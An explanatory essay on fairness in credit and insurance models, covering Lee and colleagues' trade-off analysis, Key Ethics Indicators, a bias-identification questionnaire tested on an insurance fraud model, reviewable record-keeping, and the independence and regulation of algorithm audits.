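The public data don't record defaults or credit scores, so Lee and Floridi assumed that every approved applicant repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. A model therefore counted as accurate when its decisions matched those of past lenders, in a market with a documented history of discrimination. If those lenders wrongly refused creditworthy Black applicants, a model that matched their decisions more closely would score higher on financial inclusion and also refuse more Black applicants. Lee and Floridi found that refusals of Black applicants generally rose with accuracy. They presented the study as a demonstration of a method and drew no conclusions about actual discrimination.

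Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, questions the common assumption that a formal trade-off between accuracy and fairness corresponds directly to a conflict between social values. The mortgage study illustrates the problem, since part of its trade-off may come from flawed records. A lender that relied on the chart alone might accept more refusals as necessary for accuracy instead of getting the better data it needed.

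Other researchers have still found the method useful. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, applied it to 2021 mortgage data. They recommended comparing different types of model as a low-effort first step in looking for one that performs about as well but does less harm to protected groups. They also warned that the results depend heavily on how the lender defines its objectives, and that the final choice depends on the lender's values.

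### Key Ethics Indicators

Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, turned the mortgage exercise into a general procedure with six steps:

1. Define success in ethical terms, including who could benefit or suffer harm.
2. Identify the inequalities that affect the outcome.
3. Identify biases in the data and the development process.
4. Decide what to correct, and how.
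5. Turn the objectives into measurements, called Key Ethics Indicators, and compare several models on them.
6. Select the model that best fits the decision-maker's priorities, and record why.

In hiring, for instance, the indicators might be staff turnover, performance reviews and the diversity of the people hired.

The paper also connects the fairness tests to moral philosophy. Demographic parity resembles strict equality of outcome. Equal opportunity sounds like John Rawls's principle that people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects, but Rawls also wanted to offset advantages such as wealthy parents, and the formula does not account for these.

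Fairness tests also don't measure whether a loan helps the person who gets it. In the two-group example, equal approval rates meant lending to at least eight more people who would default, and a default can shut a borrower out of later credit. People with little credit history may also lose privacy if they have to hand over browsing or location data to get a loan. Society sometimes accepts less accuracy to give people a fresh start. American credit reports, for example, drop many missed payments after seven years.

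The procedure makes a firm consider harms that a single fairness test would miss. But each added indicator makes it less likely that one model will be best on all of them, so the final choice depends more on the priorities of whoever makes it.

### Who makes the choice

The lender usually makes this choice, and it also profits from the result. Lee and Floridi assumed that the lender alone chose the model, though they acknowledged that customers and regulators might limit its freedom. Lee's work with her co-authors suggests internal review, written reasons and discrimination law as safeguards.

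For internal review, Lee and colleagues wanted legal and ethics staff to check that the chosen definition fits the firm's values and risk appetite. The American interviews suggest that such in-house staff have limited influence. Black and colleagues found that the regulated lenders they studied had dedicated fair-lending teams, but business executives could reject a team's advice if they thought a fairer model wasn't worth the cost. Many firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another asked why firms that let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

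Written reasons let a regulator check what the firm considered and rejected. American lenders often prepare such a memo when a model has a disparate impact, listing any fairer models they found and why they didn't use them. Some interviewees described searching thousands of candidate models for the fairest one within 1–2% of the original's performance. Others described defensive paperwork, and one lender often skipped statistical testing because it was confident it could justify its usual inputs. Lee and Floridi's comparison would make it harder for lenders to avoid scrutiny with such paperwork, because a lender that chose the decision tree would have to explain why $15.6 million in loans justified refusing 3.8 percentage points more of its Black applicants.

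The law is the strongest safeguard, because the firm can't overrule it. In Britain, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect, unless the firm shows that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Lee and colleagues noted that it was unclear what evidence would be enough to show this. The law therefore rules out some models but leaves the firm a wide choice among the rest.

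Legal duties also seem to need active supervision. The American interviewees said regular examinations by regulators drove their work more than the threat of lawsuits did, and one said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Another saw no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if someone required it. The sample left out smaller lenders and state regulators, and British firms face different rules, but the evidence suggests Lee's proposals would work much less well if they were voluntary.

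After the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. Courts have consistently found that the underlying law still prohibits disparate impact, but lenders now have less reason to expect an examiner to ask for their justification.

Customers have little say at any stage. Lee, Floridi and Singh wanted the business and technical owners to take part throughout, but listed customers only as a source of "potential input", alongside regulators and legal experts. In the 2020 article, customers' views count mainly through complaints and the risk of public anger. Lee and colleagues cited calls for a boycott after an investigation found insurers charging drivers named Mohammed up to £919 more. Complaints and public anger both depend on someone noticing the unfairness. A lender could give customers more influence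 within the same procedure by asking rejected applicants to help define success at the first step, before it builds any models.

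## Finding the sources of bias and auditing the whole process

A fairness test can show a bank that its model approves too few women, but not why. The old loan records might reflect past discrimination, the data might include too few women, or underwriters might override the model more often for men. Each cause needs a different remedy, and some causes have nothing to do with the model. In *Risk Identification Questionnaire for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2021), Lee and Singh therefore proposed looking for the sources of bias at every stage of a model's development.

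### The gaps in fairness toolkits

Data scientists can run the standard fairness tests with free software packages called fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee and Singh studied whether six prominent toolkits met the needs of people building commercial models. They started with a focus group, compared the toolkits' features, interviewed practitioners with experience of fairness problems, and ran an anonymous survey of data scientists and machine learning specialists.

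Practitioners found the toolkits hard to understand, adapt to their own uses and fit into their firms' processes. The toolkits covered only part of a model's development and gave little guidance on what to do about a bias. Thirunahari's *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, which summarises the study, adds that users got little help in choosing a metric and found some results overwhelming and others too simple. A bank could therefore calculate several conflicting metrics and still not know which one matters for its loans. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit "could engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

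Lee also co-authored a follow-up, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), in which 11 practitioners tried two toolkits while thinking aloud. This method shows where people get stuck better than asking them afterwards, though 11 people are too few to show how common each problem is. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) covers 50 projects, some much better maintained than others, so a bank that builds a control on a free toolkit should check that the toolkit is still maintained.

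### A questionnaire for finding bias

To fit the questionnaire into firms' existing risk procedures, Lee and Singh started from ISO 31000, an international standard for managing any kind of risk. They preferred it to standards for software or information security because bias also concerns legal and reputational risk staff.

They matched existing tools to the steps of the standard. Fairness toolkits help analyze a risk, "de-biasing" techniques help reduce it, and standard forms describing a model or dataset help record it. The weakest step was identifying the risk. Researchers had classified the types of bias, but nobody had turned a classification into a practical tool for finding bias.

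The questionnaire begins with the model's purpose and its possible benefits and harms. The other six sections follow a classification by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag, which links each type of bias to a stage of development.

| Stage | Type of bias | What goes wrong | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Historical | Accurate data reflect a world the firm doesn't want to reproduce | Discrimination in the job market has lowered some groups' incomes |
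| Data collection | Representation | The data cover some groups poorly | A mortgage company advertises mainly in white neighborhoods |
| Choosing and preparing inputs | Measurement | An input or outcome is a poor measure of the real thing, often more so for some groups | Last year's income understates the earning power of someone back from parental leave |
| Building | Aggregation | One model covers groups that need different ones | The same formula scores salaried and self-employed applicants |
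| Evaluation | Evaluation | The test data or metric hides a failure | High overall accuracy conceals poor results for recent immigrants |
| Use | Deployment | People misuse or misread the results | Underwriters treat an advisory score as final |

Most questions are about possible causes of bias, such as whether human judgment affects any of the recorded data. A "yes" means the firm should investigate further, not that the model is biased.

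This differs from a checklist, which helps people confirm they have done a known set of tasks. A good checklist is short and unambiguous, like a pilot's before takeoff. Lee and Singh argued that bias doesn't suit this format because researchers still disagree about how to detect it, and a firm can't identify the most important risks before it has found them. They saw a use for checklists later, when reviewing risks the firm already knows about.

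In her thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, Lee assigned the methods for identifying bias to the test phase, but several of the questions they involve would be more useful earlier. For example, a bank that learns during testing that its advertising missed whole neighborhoods has already collected the wrong data.

### The insurance fraud model

Lee and Singh tried the questionnaire on a real model that an insurer used to flag suspicious claims. The model's developer answered the questions without their help, and Lee and Singh then suggested what the insurer could do about each problem.

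The most serious problem was in the labels, the recorded outcomes the model learns from. The insurer labelled every claim it hadn't investigated as honest, although the developer assumed a significant share of fraud went undetected. A model trained on these labels learns to find the kinds of fraud that investigators already look for.

The labels can also show a difference between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. If investigators check a random half of the first group's claims and a random tenth of the second's, and recognize every fraud they check, they will find about ten cases in the first group and two in the second. The first group then appears five times as fraudulent. A model trained on these records would send more of the first group's claims to investigators, who would find more fraud there and add it to the next round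 of training data.

Claim handlers were another possible source of bias, because they entered most of the data and their judgments could affect what they wrote. The developer suggested that misunderstandings with claimants who spoke little English might lower the quality of those claimants' records. Adjusting the model could not recover details that a handler never wrote down. Lee and Singh proposed checking for this problem and, if necessary, retraining staff or hiring people who speak other languages.

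Proven fraud was also rare, seldom above 2% of claims. At that rate, a model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. A model's performance on small groups is even harder to assess. If 200 of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, a group that made 5% of the claims would account for about ten of the frauds. Missing one more would lower the group's detection rate by about ten percentage points.

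Human investigators reviewed the claims that the model flagged, and their decisions were its main source of feedback. Lee and Singh noted that investigators might trust the flags too readily, in which case their findings would seem to confirm the model's mistakes.

They ended the case with a hypothetical choice among seven models. The one that caught the most fraud wrongly flagged 35% of honest claims from minority groups. Another caught nearly as much but wrongly flagged 30%, so the insurer might prefer it because it would wrongly flag 50 fewer of every 1,000 honest claims from these groups. But the comparison leaves out the rate for everyone else. If the second model wrongly flagged only 5% of other honest claims, it would still treat minorities much worse than everyone else. The insurer would also have to calculate these rates from its own records, which count undetected fraud as honest.

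One way to get better labels is to investigate a random sample of claims that nobody suspects, which resembles the experimental lending that Lee has suggested for banks. In their 2026 paper on uncertainty, Lee and colleagues distinguish problems that require better data collection from those that arise in use and require monitoring or experiments. Missed fraud is mostly the second kind of problem. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations would catch about 20 frauds but also subject about 980 honest customers to extra checks.

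The case shows that the questionnaire can lead a developer to write down problems that a fairness metric would miss. It doesn't show how many of these problems the developer already knew about, or whether any of the suspected biases affected claimants.

### What the practitioner survey can show

Lee and Singh also surveyed practitioners, recruiting them through direct contacts and online data science groups. Of the 105 people who started the survey, 78 completed at least one section and 29 finished. Respondents read the questionnaire with their own work in mind and gave their opinions.

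Of those who answered, 86% agreed that the questionnaire helps diagnose unexpected issues, 62% agreed that it would be easy to integrate into existing processes, and 65% said their organization would use it. The questionnaire averaged 65.3 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, between the typical scores for products that users call "OK" (50.9) and "good" (71.4).

It is unclear how many people these percentages represent. The first two fit the 29 who finished, since 25 of 29 is 86% and 18 of 29 is 62%. But Lee and Singh also wrote that only 11.5% of the 105 respondents, or about 12 people, disagreed that the questionnaire can diagnose unexpected issues. If 25 of 29 agreed, at most four disagreed. The 11.5% also matches nine of the 78 who completed at least one section, and 67 of 78 is also 86%. The number who agreed could therefore be as low as 25 or as high as 67.

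Lee and Singh acknowledged that people who finished were probably better informed and more passionate about bias than most practitioners, so the larger number wouldn't make the sample representative. The dropout rate was similar in the 2022 toolkit survey, which 71 people started and 21 finished.

A survey like this can still reveal objections. Three respondents wanted a scoring system, some found the questionnaire too long, and others thought bias was irrelevant to them because they didn't use personal data. Lee and Singh replied that a firm can't weight risks before analyzing them. This is reasonable for a single model, but a bank with hundreds of models would need some way to decide which to examine first.

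The survey can't show that the questionnaire finds biases that teams would otherwise miss. To test that, researchers could give teams the same model with several known flaws, have half of the teams use the questionnaire, and compare how many flaws each group found. They would also need to count false alarms, because a questionnaire that raises dozens of minor concerns could distract a team from the serious ones.

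### Records that an outsider can follow

The questionnaire depends on honest answers from people who know the system, and an outsider needs evidence to check those answers. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) proposed that organizations keep records throughout a decision process so that others can review it. They called this reviewability and borrowed the idea from administrative law, under which courts examine how a public body reached a decision as well as the decision itself.

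Cobbe and her co-authors treated an automated decision as the work of an organization. The process starts when someone decides to commission a system, continues as people build and use it, and includes the consequences and any later investigation. Different people may work on each part, so no single person can explain the whole process.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who recently returned from maternity leave. An explanation of the model might show that low income reduced her score. To find out whether the refusal was fair, a reviewer would need more:

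- **Commissioning:** why the bank wanted the model, what harms it considered, and who approved the project.
- **Building:** where the training data came from, how the developers defined income, and which groups they included in their tests.
- **Use:** the data the bank held on this applicant, the version of the model, her score, the cut-off, and whether an underwriter reviewed the case.
- **Consequences:** what the bank told her, whether she complained, what happened to the complaint, and whether others had similar experiences.

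The reviewer might learn from these records that the bank averaged her income over 12 months, including her leave, and that the developers never tested the model on people with a gap in earnings. The underwriter could override the score but almost never did. Customer service had received similar complaints but had no procedure for passing them to the developers. With these findings, which an explanation of the score alone would not have provided, the bank could correct how it measures income and reconsider the other applicants affected.

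*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of judging a system by its results alone. The study used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of making predictions about students' success fairer. It simulated a college that buys a model from a vendor and can't change it. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them. Two of them favored groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Someone who checked only the college's fairness metrics could have seen an improvement and missed this mistake, which a record of how the adjustments worked would have shown. The study covers only one college, but a bank that adjusts a vendor's credit scores could make the same error.

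Record-keeping has drawbacks. Detailed files on refused applicants create a privacy risk, and a bank could produce thousands of pages without recording the most important disagreement. Staff who expect outsiders to read their notes may also write less candidly. And records help an outsider only if the bank has to hand them over.

### Who should do the audit

Lee and Singh left open who should use their questionnaire. They suggested the firm's internal audit or model validation team, an independent third party, or the development team with help from legal staff.

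Internal teams know the system best. They can examine confidential data, interview the developers and stop a bad model before it reaches customers. The European Union's AI Act relies on this knowledge to some extent, since it lets the provider of a credit-scoring system do the required assessment itself. But internal auditors work for the firm they are judging, and the public rarely sees their reports. Executives can also overrule them, as American fair-lending teams have found.

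A consultancy can bring specialists and experience of working with many firms, and its contract can give it access to the model. But the client pays the fee and usually decides what the consultancy examines. A bank could commission a review of its model's accuracy but not of the advertising that determines who applies.

The conflict is greater when the same consultancy sells both advice and assurance. If it designed a bank's controls, an unfavorable audit would mean criticizing its own work and might lose it further business. Putting advisers and auditors in separate departments, as Deloitte does, reduces the pressure on individuals, but the firm still earns money from both. Both departments may also miss the same problems if they work from the firm's own library of controls. The safest rule is that a firm shouldn't audit a system it helped to design or control, even if different employees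 do the work.

Regulators, or researchers with a legal right of access, don't depend on the bank for fees and may be free to publish what they find. They can also look for patterns across several lenders. But they know each system less well and can't examine every new version. Outsiders without legal access can do much less. Journalists can request car insurance quotes under different names, but they can't easily submit thousands of fictitious loan applications, and they never see the records of real ones.

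For a bank's loan model, these roles work best together. Internal staff should test every release, an auditor who had no part in the design should periodically examine the whole process, and the regulator should be able to read the records and repeat the tests. The regulator's access matters most because it gives the staff and the auditor a reason to be thorough.

### Audit standards and British policy

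Anyone can call themselves an algorithm auditor, and standards for the work are recent. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. The newer standard builds on general certification rules that address the conflict between advice and assurance by barring certifiers from advising clients on the management systems they certify. But the certificate covers an organization's procedures, so a certified bank could still have a loan model that treats women unfairly.

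The British government has favored voluntary measures. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It also planned to bring together a group of organizations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems. The government recognized that auditors often can't get the information they need. A code of ethics could discourage auditors from checking their own firm's work, but a bank could still refuse to open its records under a voluntary scheme.

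Compulsory audits need enforcement too. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.
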